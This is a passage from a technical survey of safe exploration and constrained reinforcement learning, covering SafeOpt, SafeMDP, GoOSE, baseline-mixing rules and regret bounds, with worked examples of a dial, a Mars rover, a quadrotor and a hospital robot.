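Caution also has a downside when no mistake is catastrophic. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a learner that classifies a sequence of items and may decline to answer. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some sequence of $T$ items makes the learner either give on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ wrong answers or abstain mistakenly on the order of $T^{1-\alpha}$ times. With a million items and $\alpha = 1/3$, that is 100 wrong answers or 10,000 mistaken abstentions, ignoring constants.

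The abstention model leaves out some of what makes unknown constraints hard. The algorithm needs to know $L$ and the noise level, and a sudden jump in reward, such as the edge of a cliff, breaks the Lipschitz assumption. Inputs that drift over time break the assumption of a fixed distribution. Abstaining is always harmless in the model, but a car on a motorway can't simply do nothing. Liaw and Plaut also point out that no error in their model is permanently irreparable, since any finite loss becomes negligible if $T$ is large enough. A state the agent can never leave is different, because a longer horizon only adds to the loss.

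The algorithm also uses a commitment as evidence only about the cube where it happened, even though it is evidence about the neighbouring cubes too, because the reward can't change quickly between them. And the trusted region never grows, even when results near its edge are good. Liaw and Plaut suggest that once a cube has proved good, the agent could have grounds to extend the region around it.

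## How can a learner widen a safe region without leaving it?

To widen a trusted region, a learner needs a rule for how much a good result at one point reveals about the points around it. The Lipschitz bound that Liaw and Plaut place on reward provides one when it applies to safety instead. Let $g(x)$ measure the safety of a decision $x$, so that $x$ is safe if $g(x) \ge 0$, and suppose that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

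$$g(x) \ge g(x') - L\,|x - x'|,$$

so a reading at $x'$ certifies every decision within a distance of $g(x')/L$.

### One dial and a known slope

Suppose an engineer controls a machine with one dial, $x$, which she can turn to any value at any time. She knows that $g(0) = 1$ and that the slope of $g$ is never steeper than 2. Since $g$ needs at least half a unit to fall from 1 to 0, every setting up to 0.5 is safe. She tries 0.5 and measures $g(0.5) = 0.8$, so the next $0.8/2 = 0.4$ units are also safe, and the range she knows is safe now extends to 0.9. She can repeat this as long as the readings stay above 0, trying only settings she already knows are safe.

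These guarantees depend on the assumed slope limit of 2. If the slope can reach 4, the reading at 0 guarantees safety only up to 0.25, and her first step, to 0.5, may be unsafe because safety there could be as low as −1. If she reads 0.8 there, the guaranteed safe range ends at 0.7, not 0.9, and safety at 0.9 could be −0.8. She can't detect the error from that reading, because a fall of 0.2 over half a unit is consistent with either value of $L$.

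Even with the right constant, she may never find the best setting. Suppose $g$ falls to 0 at 1.2 and stays negative until 1.5, and the machine works best at 2, which is safe. Because $g(1.2) = 0$, $g(x')$ is at most $2(1.2 - x')$ at any lower setting $x'$. A reading at $x'$ certifies settings only up to $x' + g(x')/2$, which is at most 1.2, so no series of readings can get her across the gap. With a second dial she might find a way round it, unless unsafe settings surround the start.

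### Error bars from a Gaussian process

Real readings are noisy, so the learner also needs error bars. Most methods of this kind get them from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The user chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. This covariance usually falls with distance, at a rate that depends on a parameter called the lengthscale. Given some readings, standard formulas give a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every point, including untried ones. The standard deviation is small near the readings and grows away from them.

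For example, suppose that before any reading the safety of each setting has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the learner then gets a noiseless reading of 1. At a setting whose safety has correlation $\rho$ with that reading, the new mean is $\rho$ and the new standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A learner that wants the mean to be at least two standard deviations above 0 needs

$$\rho \ge 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \rho \ge 0.89.$$

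With the common squared-exponential kernel, this holds up to about 0.47 lengthscales from the reading. Doubling the lengthscale doubles that distance, so a long lengthscale has the same effect as a small $L$. A learner can go wrong by assuming a lengthscale that is too long or an $L$ that is too small.

### SafeOpt

The best-known algorithm built on these ideas is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It treated safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extend it to any number of constraints $g_i$ that are separate from the performance $f$. Their version works as follows:

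1. Start from a set of settings known to be safe. They may perform badly.
2. For performance and for each constraint, compute a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ at every setting, using $\mu \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$. Keep the tightest bounds found so far, so that a setting once certified stays certified.
3. Certify a setting $x$ if, for every constraint $i$, some setting $x'$ in the current safe set has $l_i(x') - L\lVert x - x'\rVert \ge 0$.
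4. List the possible optima. These are the certified settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
5. List the expanders, which are certified settings where a reading as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new setting.
6. From the two lists together, try the setting with the widest interval for any of the functions. Add the readings and go back to step 2.

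Whenever the user stops, the algorithm recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

The engineer's dial illustrates the choice in step 6, with the Lipschitz bounds as the intervals. After the reading of 1 at 0, safety at 0.3 lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and safety at 0.5 lies between 0 and 2. Both settings are expanders, since a reading of 1.6 at 0.3 would certify settings up to 1.1, and a reading of 2 at 0.5 would certify settings up to 1.5. SafeOpt tries 0.5 first because its interval is wider. There is no reason to try 0 again, because safety there is already known exactly. The two lists also save experiments, because a setting that can neither be the best nor enlarge the safe set never needs a test, however uncertain its performance.

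Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the algorithm tries is safe, and that after a finite number of trials its recommendation is within $\varepsilon$ of the best setting in the safely reachable region. This region contains every setting a learner could certify as safe from the starting set if it knew each constraint to within $\varepsilon$ at every setting it had tried. On the dial, the region ends before 1.2, so the theorem doesn't require the algorithm to find the excellent setting at 2. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the theorem and still perform poorly if a gap separates its starting set from the best settings.

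### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of this approach on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. In each five-second test, the drone had to move one metre. Two numbers, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacted to errors in position and to speed. The researchers considered 10,000 combinations of gains, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. Their safety constraint was a minimum level of performance, which ruled out controllers much worse than the poor one they started with.

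After 30 experiments, the algorithm had found a controller with a smooth, fast response, and no test had fallen below the floor. It first tested gains very close to the starting pair, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally searched more finely around the best results. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable controller, with both gains set to 0.1, where its uncertainty was greatest.

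Thirty tests without a failure are only weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the tests were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

SafeOpt enforces only the constraints it is given, and in a later experiment a missing constraint led to a crash. The team had switched to a more sophisticated controller with two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio, and at first constrained only performance. Starting from a time constant of 0.9, the algorithm classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. Short time constants make the drone chase its target aggressively and amplify measurement noise, and the team stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. They then added a second constraint, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. With both constraints, the algorithm stayed within the limits and moved to higher damping,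 which made slightly shorter time constants safe.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also used what the drone had learned at one speed to fly safely at another. The drone first learned to follow a circle of radius one metre at 1 m/s. The team then extended the results to faster flight with a kernel based on the assumption that similar speeds are similarly safe. They always chose the highest speed for which the algorithm had certified some parameters. The drone reached 1.8 m/s, and going any faster would have broken the limit on its tracking error. The method assumes that at least one certified setting exists for every speed the drone has to fly. If none exists, the algorithm has to stop for expert input.

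### A safe place with no safe way back

The engineer can jump from one dial setting to another, but a rover has to drive across the ground in between. A crater floor may be flat and safe to stand on, but the rover may be unable to climb out. A place certified as safe may also be useless because every route to it crosses dangerous ground.

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the chance of getting home, so their definition covers the crater. They prove that the resulting constraint is NP-hard by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives such as "A, or not B, or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The way home passes through one junction for each clause. Each junction has three gates, and a gate opens only if its alternative is true. The agent doesn't know the values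 and treats every combination as equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether safe policies exist would therefore solve every such puzzle fast.

Moldovan and Abbeel get round this by imposing a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. They replace the many possible worlds with a single average one, and subtract a penalty for each transition the agent is unsure of. Suppose a rover's way home has one doubtful step, which is passable with probability 0.8 and otherwise blocked for good. In the average world, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the rover can keep trying, so it is certain to get home eventually. The penalty is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ per attempt. The rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4, and the estimated chance of getting home falls to 0.6.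 The true chance is 0.8, so the method errs on the safe side, here by estimating twice the true risk. Planning then splits into two manageable problems, which are finding the best policy for returning from each state and then finding the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return high enough.

They simulated this for 15,000 steps on a terrain model of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The table shows how much the entropy of the rover's height map fell, which is a measure of how much the rover learned.

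| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint based on the average world without the penalty did just as badly, even when it required a 0.98 probability of return. So in this case safety didn't reduce exploration. But the largest gain came from accepting a 30% risk of no return, which few mission planners would do. No policy could guarantee a return.

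### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, avoid most of the computational difficulty with a stronger assumption. Their rover knows exactly where each action leads, and is unsure only whether each place is safe. The question of return then becomes a search on a known map. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the rover visit a state only if it meets three conditions:

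- The lower bounds on safety certify it.
- The rover can reach it in one step from the states it could already visit.
- From there, the rover can get back to those states through certified states only.

In each round, SafeMDP updates the set of states that meet all three conditions and finds the expanders among them. It picks the expander with the widest interval, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path, and takes a reading. It stops when it has estimated the safety of every expander to within $\varepsilon$. It can also handle constraints on actions, such as driving up a slope, by treating each action as an extra state the rover passes through.

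With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually maps everything that any algorithm could certify from the same start with readings accurate to $\varepsilon$. Turchetta and colleagues believed this was the first guarantee of complete exploration for an MDP with a safety constraint. The initial states must meet the same standard as all the others, so the rover must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the initial set. A single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself.

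"Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes" tests the SafeMDP algorithm on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the safety limit was set at 25° to leave a margin. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action.

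They also compared it with simpler versions. A rover that checked for safety but not for a way back soon got stuck. One that checked for a way back but ignored the slopes crossed the rim of the crater and later attempted an unsafe action, because the model treats Mars as flat, and on flat ground every place has a way back. Random exploration eventually failed in the same way. A rover that did everything except look for expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

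Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and useful exploration at this resolution. A rover on unfamiliar ground would have to operate without that tuning.

### Mapping only what matters

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region, which is wasteful if the agent only needs to reach a particular place. For example, a robot crossing a room doesn't have to find out whether it can safely go behind every chair.

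*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, which directs exploration towards a goal. It keeps a pessimistic set of decisions the agent has certified as safe and an optimistic set of all those that could still turn out to be safe. An ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety proposes a decision from the optimistic set. If the decision is also in the pessimistic set, the agent carries it out. Otherwise GoOSE takes readings inside the pessimistic set, at the points most likely to help certify a path to the proposal. Eventually it either certifies the proposal or drops it from the optimistic set, in which case the algorithm proposes another.

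GoOSE can also certify more states from each reading. Suppose the safety of each state in a chain is enough to certify the next one. SafeMDP's safe set grows by one state per round, so it needs $m-1$ rounds to cover a chain of $m$ states. GoOSE repeats the certification until nothing changes, so it covers the chain in one round.

The researchers took maps from 16 places on Mars, with four start-goal pairs on each. They compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and with SEO, a 2018 algorithm that also aims for a goal but isn't guaranteed to find a path if one exists. The figures are geometric means, as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

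| Algorithm | Readings before the first path to the goal | Cost of travel while exploring | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest readings, but the rover drove much less with SEO, which is designed to limit travel. Turchetta and colleagues suggest lowering GoOSE's priority for distant states, which would reduce travel. Before each run, they fitted the model to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map. Satellites could provide such data on Mars, but a household robot has no equivalent source.

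GoOSE needs another algorithm to supply its goals. In SNO-MDP, by contrast, Wachi and Sui handle safety and reward in one procedure. Both are unknown at the start, and their rover models each with its own Gaussian process. It first widens the safe region, then looks for the policy with the highest discounted reward inside it. They prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal with high probability, and that the rover satisfies the safety constraint. The near-optimality guarantee covers only the final policy, not the reward the rover misses while widening the safe region. To shorten that phase, they add ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety), which speeds up convergence and keeps the probabilistic guarantees. They tested the method on synthetic worlds and in a simulation with real Mars terrain data.

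### Turning optimistic choices into safe ones

GoOSE's pair of safe sets also appears in a much more general theory. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) consider a learner that chooses one action per round for $T$ rounds. An adversary may choose the circumstances and the losses. After each round, the learner sees the loss that every action would have incurred, but it gets a noisy reading of the constraint only for the action it took. It knows a few actions that are safe in all circumstances, and it must satisfy the constraint in every round. Sridharan and Yoo measure its regret against the best single action that would have been safe throughout.

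One algorithm keeps every constraint function that still fits the readings. An action belongs to the optimistic set if at least one of these functions allows it, and to the pessimistic set if all of them do. A standard learning algorithm that doesn't account for safety chooses an action from the optimistic set. A mapping then replaces that action with one from the pessimistic set, which the learner takes.

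Suppose a robot chooses a speed $a$ between 0 and 1, standing still is safe, and the constraint is $\theta a \le 1$ for some unknown $\theta$ between 1 and 2. Speeds up to 0.5 are certainly safe, and speeds up to 1 may be. If the standard algorithm picks 1, the mapping scales it down to 0.5. The robot drives at 0.5 and gets a noisy reading of $0.5\,\theta$, which narrows the range for $\theta$ and so helps determine which higher speeds are safe. Once the range has narrowed to between 1.2 and 1.3, speeds up to about 0.77 are certainly safe and speeds up to about 0.83 may be, so the robot loses little speed by staying within the certain limit.

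Such a mapping doesn't always exist. Suppose there are only two actions. One is safe and always loses 1. The other loses nothing but may be forbidden, and the safe action gives the same readings whether or not the other is forbidden. The learner can then never certify the better action, and if that action is allowed, the learner's regret grows by 1 every round. This is another case of the unsafe gap, and it resembles Liaw and Plaut's example in which the safe exit isn't good enough.

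Sridharan and Yoo express the difference as a quantity $V_t(\kappa)$. It measures how much the learner loses in round $t$ by playing the safe substitute, with credit at a rate $\kappa$ for what the substitute reveals about the constraint. Up to constants, they prove that

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \inf_{\kappa}\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\kappa) + \kappa \inf_{\alpha}\Big[\alpha T + \frac{E(\alpha)\,R_{\text{est}}}{\alpha}\Big]\Big\} + R_{\text{learn}}.$$

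$R_{\text{learn}}$ is the regret of the standard algorithm, and $R_{\text{est}}$ is the total squared error in estimating the constraint. $E(\alpha)$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each could still surprise a learner that had seen all the earlier ones. If the learner has a finite list of possible constraints, $E(\alpha)$ is less than the length of the list, and $R_{\text{est}}$ grows with the logarithm of that length. Setting $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ then makes the term in square brackets grow only as $\sqrt{T}$.

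The remaining term is the sum of the $V_t$. Sridharan and Yoo also prove a lower bound showing that no safe algorithm can make its average regret vanish if the average of $V_t$ stays large as $T$ grows. For linear constraints, scaling as in the robot's case gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the best earlier result in the same setting. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The problem is much easier if the constraint only has to hold on average, as with a limit on expected total cost.

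### Who knows how smooth the constraint is?

All these guarantees, except those of Moldovan and Abbeel's method and Sridharan and Yoo's general theory, assume that the user knows how fast safety can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on this rate, the Lipschitz constant, is hard to choose, and that a wrong value can make the algorithm too cautious or unsafe. In their experiments they drop the constant and certify a setting as safe whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound is at least 0. The algorithm is still provably safe if the error bars are right, but the proof that it explores everything reachable no longer applies. The choice of kernel is also an assumption about how fast safety can change, because the steepest slope likely under the prior depends on the ratio of the prior standard deviation to the lengthscale.

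The error bars also depend on something the user doesn't know. For SafeOpt with several constraints, the theorem sets their width at

$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

standard deviations. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\gamma$ measures how much the readings so far could have revealed. $B$ bounds the norm of the unknown functions, which is large if they are irregular by the standards of the kernel. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the width is about 2.5 if $B = 1$ and 11.5 if $B = 10$. So the outcome depends mostly on $B$, which describes the very functions the learner is trying to discover.

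The theorem for SafeMDP uses a formula that gives a much larger value, $\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$. After 525 readings, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a favorably low $\gamma_t = 1$, the error bars extend almost 490 standard deviations on each side. With error bars that wide, a rover would hardly leave its starting place. In their tests, Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 2 for SafeMDP and 3 for GoOSE, and the quadrotor team used a width of two standard deviations.

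These constants limit the risk of each test, not of the whole run. If a setting's lower bound is exactly 0 and lies two standard deviations below the mean, it has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent tests like that would have about a 50% chance of at least one failure. Few tests are so close to the edge, and the quadrotor's settings turned out to be conservative, so the real risk was probably much lower. But the experiments show that the method works with constants the theorems don't cover.

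Estimating smoothness from the data as they arrive is risky because a cautious learner collects its first readings close together in a part of the space that is already safe, and those readings may make the function look smoother than it is elsewhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the kernel's parameters in advance because error bars fitted during the search may fail to contain the true function.

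The user can also assume that safety may change very fast, but then needs many more experiments. Suppose safety falls towards an edge with a slope of 1, and let $L$ be the steepest slope the user assumes is possible. With $L = 2$, each reading halves the remaining distance to the edge, so seven readings cover 99% of it. With $L = 20$, each reading covers 5% of the remaining distance, and the same progress takes 90 readings.

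Fiedler and colleagues (2024) make this criticism at length in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They object that typical implementations set the error bars by rules of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee, and they propose two alternatives. The first is a version of SafeOpt that uses recent, tighter bounds for Gaussian processes, so it can run with the error bars the theory requires. It still needs a value for $B$, which they regard as a central obstacle to real use. The second removes $B$ from the safety argument. It certifies settings from a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit on the noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to decide where to measure next. On the engineer's dial, if readings can be off by at most 0.1, a reading of 0.8 at 0.5 guarantees a true value of at least 0.7 and certifies settings up to 0.85 instead of 0.9. A badly chosen kernel then wastes experiments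 but can't cause an unsafe one. The user still has to supply $L$, which is often more natural for an engineer to estimate than the norm of an unknown function, but is no easier to verify from safe readings alone.

### Starting from a safe policy

The tests so far involve two parameters or a grid map, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say their algorithm is mostly suited to problems with few dimensions. Recent work tries to preserve the principle in larger problems by learning a model of how the world responds to actions. Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a larger safe zone yields more data, the data narrow the range of possible next states, and the narrower range lets the learner certify a larger zone. Their algorithm alternates between enlarging the zone and narrowing the range until it can improve neither.

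SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), starts from a safe baseline policy instead of a set of safe states. The baseline can be slow and overcautious, and may come from a simulator or earlier data. The agent learns a model with error bars and explores optimistically, but returns control to the baseline when a pessimistic estimate shows that exploring further could exceed the cost limit. Suppose the household robot, whose limit is 0.45, has used 0.2. It may make an exploratory move if that move, followed by the baseline, could add at most 0.2, for a total of 0.4, but the baseline takes over if the move could bring the total to 0.5.

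The baseline replaces the safe way back that SafeMDP requires. The agent only needs to stay where this trusted policy can finish the task, so it doesn't have to return to a particular place. The paper proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning, bounds its regret, and reports tests on standard benchmarks and real hardware. The user no longer has to specify how fast safety changes from one place to the next, but must still supply a safe baseline, and the true values must still fall within the model's error bars.

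## What does it cost to learn a limit over many attempts?

A safe baseline policy like the one SOOPER starts from protects the agent, but every episode spent following it earns only the baseline's reward. Theorists have worked out how much reward an agent loses this way when it repeats the same task, observes the cost of each attempt, and must keep the expected cost per attempt below a limit.

For example, a hospital robot might make the same 10-step delivery round every night. At each step it is in one of 20 places, chooses among 4 actions, and disturbs patients by an amount between 0 and 1. The hospital wants the expected disturbance per round to be at most 5. The robot doesn't know how much each action disturbs patients or exactly where each action leads, and it gets noisy readings only for the actions it takes. It starts every round from the same place, so a bad night doesn't leave it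 worse off for the next one.

### The learning loop

Most algorithms for this problem are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost:

1. For each step, place and action, average the rewards and costs observed so far, and count where the robot went next.
2. Put an error bar on every average.
3. Take the top of the error bar as the reward, and the top of the error bar as the cost.
4. Solve the linear program with these figures. The solution is the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.
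5. Follow that policy for one episode. If no policy qualifies, follow the safe baseline.
6. Add the new observations and repeat.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, use error bars of width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{N}}$$

after $N$ visits, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of places, $A$ the number of actions and $K$ the number of episodes. The parameter $\delta$ controls the chance that any error bar fails during the whole run. For 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the width is 0.43 after 100 visits and 0.043 after 10,000.

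Suppose the readings along a quick route total 3.65 per round on average. After 100 visits to each of its ten steps, the error bars add about 4.35, so the route's pessimistic cost is 8. After about 1,040 visits to each step, the pessimistic cost falls to 5, and the robot may take the route every night.

This leaves out uncertainty about where the robot's actions lead. The robot may have exact data on how quiet a side corridor is but not on how often a turn takes it into the ward instead. A policy can then pass the test under the estimated transitions but break the limit under the real ones. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third term to each cost, large enough to cover the effect of errors in the transitions. According to them, the first method with provably sublinear regret and no violation was OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues, 2021), which used such a term. Later work has mostly focused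 on shrinking the term, because an unnecessarily large one rules out good policies.

Earlier proofs multiplied each transition error by $H$, the most that the remaining steps could cost. Yu and colleagues use the variance of the remaining cost instead. The sum of these variances over an episode is far smaller than the worst case at every step would suggest, which reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Their algorithm, DOPE+, has a regret bound of order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}$ divided by the slack that the baseline leaves under the limit. For the hospital robot, this bound is about 14 times smaller than OptPess-LP's.

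The constants in the proof are much less encouraging. With 10,000 rounds, the allowance in Yu and colleagues' theorem exceeds ten million per step in every round, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. Used literally, that allowance would rule out every policy, and the robot would never leave its baseline. To learn within that time, the robot would need smaller constants, which the theorem doesn't cover.

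### Mixing in a safe baseline

At 100 visits the quick route is too risky to take every night, but the robot needs some 940 more visits to clear it. It can get them by taking the route on some nights and following the baseline on the others. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule that sets the proportions. Let $d$ be the limit, $b$ an upper bound on the baseline's expected cost, and $u$ the pessimistic cost of a candidate policy. If $u$ is above $d$, the robot runs the candidate with probability

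$$\frac{d-b}{u-b}.$$

With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 2 and a candidate whose cost may be as high as 8, the probability of choosing the candidate is $3/6$, or one half. The mixture's expected cost is then at most $\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 8 = 5$. If the baseline cost is 4.5, the probability falls to $0.5/3.5$, or one seventh.

The share rises as the error bars shrink. While the robot gathers the missing visits, it spends about 220 nights on the baseline if the baseline costs 2, and about 1,330 if it costs 4.5. The second baseline leaves one sixth as much slack, so the robot needs it on six times as many nights.

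Zuo and Stradi guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. But the robot tosses the coin once, at the start of the night, and follows the chosen policy for the whole round. On nights when it runs the candidate, the expected cost may be 8. Those nights still count as safe, as did the household robot's trips across the rug. The hospital may accept this if it cares about average disturbance over a month, but not if it promised patients a limit for each night.

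The C-UCRL algorithm of Zheng and Ratliff (2020) alternates instead of tossing a coin. In its $k$th stage, it follows the baseline for $h$ steps, updates its estimates, and then follows the solution of the linear program for $(k-1)h$ steps. After 100 stages, the baseline accounts for about 2% of all steps. The setting is easier because the agent already knows its transition probabilities and the limit applies only to each policy's long-run average cost.

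C-UCRL satisfies the limit throughout learning with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its regret after $T$ steps is of order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 31,600 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Simple counting gives the same exponent. The baseline runs for about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ steps, so its data alone narrow the error bars only to about $T^{-1/4}$, and an error of that size on each of $T$ steps adds up to $T^{3/4}$.

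After the first $h$ steps, the error bars may still be so wide that no policy qualifies. Zheng and Ratliff keep running the baseline until one does, but they leave a theoretical guarantee for this stage to future work.

### The baseline's margin and the Slater margin

With several limits $d_i$ and upper bounds $b_i$ on the baseline's costs, the baseline's margin is the smallest slack it is sure to leave:

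$$m = \min_i\,(d_i - b_i).$$

The Slater margin is the largest slack that any policy can leave under all the limits at once:

$$\rho = \max_\pi \min_i\,\big(d_i - V_{c_i}^{\pi}\big).$$

Unlike the baseline's margin $m$, the Slater margin $\rho$ depends only on the task, not on which baseline the designer supplies. If the quietest possible round has a cost of 1, the hospital robot has $\rho = 4$, even if its baseline has a cost of 4.5 and therefore $m = 0.5$.

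These margins determine how much reward the robot must give up to reduce its cost. If a policy exceeds the limit by $\Delta$, the robot can meet the limit by running the quietest policy instead with probability $\Delta/(\Delta+\rho)$. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so switching loses at most $H$ in reward, and the mixture loses at most $\Delta H/\rho$ on average. A robot that knows the quietest policy therefore gives up at most 2.5 units of reward per unit of cost removed, while a robot that has only the baseline with $m = 0.5$ may have to give up as many as 20.

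As the robot learns, the possible excess in round $k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the total over $K$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{K}$. The main term in the regret is then of order $\sqrt{K}/m$, as in the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE+. Both bounds also contain a term of order $1/m^2$ when $m$ is below 1.

Zuo and Stradi study a harder version, in which the rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next while the costs keep the same distribution. A 2025 analysis of S-OPS, the algorithm that uses the mixing rule above, gave a regret bound of order $\sqrt{K}/m^2$ for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi reduce this to $\sqrt{K}/m$ without changing the algorithm. Their proof weights the uncertainty about a candidate by the probability that the candidate runs, whereas the earlier proof counted it in full in every episode. A small margin makes candidates run less often, which lowers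 this weight and partly offsets the regret that the small margin adds.

Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, looks for a better baseline before it pursues reward. It finds the policy that would leave the most slack if every uncertain cost turned out low, which gives an optimistic estimate of $\rho$. It then computes how much slack that policy would leave if the costs turned out high. Once this figure, or the original baseline's margin, reaches half the optimistic estimate, the search ends and the algorithm adopts the policy with that margin as its baseline. Until then, it tries the policy in a safe mixture with the original baseline and updates its estimates. The regret is of order

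$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{m\rho},$$

so a poor baseline adds a one-off cost instead of a larger loss throughout. For the hospital robot with $m = 0.5$ and $\rho = 4$, this makes the main term eight times smaller.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For the first term, they consider an attractive action whose cost is either exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt{K}$ above it. The learner can't tell which is true within $K$ episodes. To be safe in both cases, it has to give other actions a probability of about $1/(\rho\sqrt{K})$ in every episode, which adds up to about $\sqrt{K}/\rho$ over $K$ episodes.

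The argument for the second term uses two attractive actions, only one of which has the margin $\rho$, and two possible worlds that differ in which action that is. A policy that is safe in both worlds can choose these actions with a combined probability of only about $m/\rho$. Each trial provides information of order $\rho^2$, so an episode provides about $m\rho$. The learner therefore needs about $1/(m\rho)$ episodes to find out which world it is in, and spends most of them on the baseline.

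These results describe how regret scales, but they don't predict how a particular robot will do. With $X$ states, where each place counts separately at each step, the full bound for MA-OPS is of order

$$\frac{H^2 X\sqrt{AK}}{\rho} + \frac{H^2X^3A}{m\rho}.$$

The hospital robot has about 200 such states. A robot that never earns anything has a regret of at most 10 per round. If we set the hidden constants to one and ignore logarithms, the bound falls below 10 per round only after about 170 million rounds, or about 470,000 years at one round per night. The bound for S-OPS takes about as long.

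### When violations cancel

Many other guarantees bound only the plain sum of violations, in which good episodes offset bad ones. If the hospital robot's expected cost alternates between 6 and 4, the sum after 1,000 nights is zero, even though the robot exceeded the limit on 500 of them.

Yu and colleagues point out that this kind of oscillation occurs in practice. It results naturally from learning by penalties. After a few loud nights, the algorithm raises the penalty for noise until the robot becomes very quiet, then lowers it again because the noise is below the limit.

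*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) uses the stronger measures, which count only the positive parts of violation and regret. The linear-program method of Efroni and colleagues already had a bound of $\sqrt{K}$ on both over $K$ episodes, but the first penalty method with a bound of this kind, from 2024, reached only $K^{0.93}$. For a million episodes, $K^{0.93}$ is about 380,000, while $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000.

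Stradi and colleagues reach $\sqrt{K}$ with a penalty method. After each episode, their algorithm sets the penalty for each constraint to 0 if the policy meets the limit according to an optimistic estimate of its cost, and to $(H+1)/\rho$ per unit of cost if it doesn't. The larger penalty is just enough to outweigh any gain from breaking a limit. That gain is at most $H/\rho$ in reward per unit of excess, since otherwise mixing the policy with the quietest one would beat the best feasible policy. For the hospital robot, the larger penalty is $11/4 = 2.75$.

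However, the algorithm needs $\rho$ as an input. If the designer enters 4 when the true value is 1, the penalty is still 2.75, but a violation could gain up to 10 per unit. The method doesn't need a safe baseline, but in exchange it allows a total violation of order $\sqrt{K}$. Over a million nights, that averages about 0.001 per night, again ignoring constants, but the early nights may be far worse.

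### What a small tolerance saves

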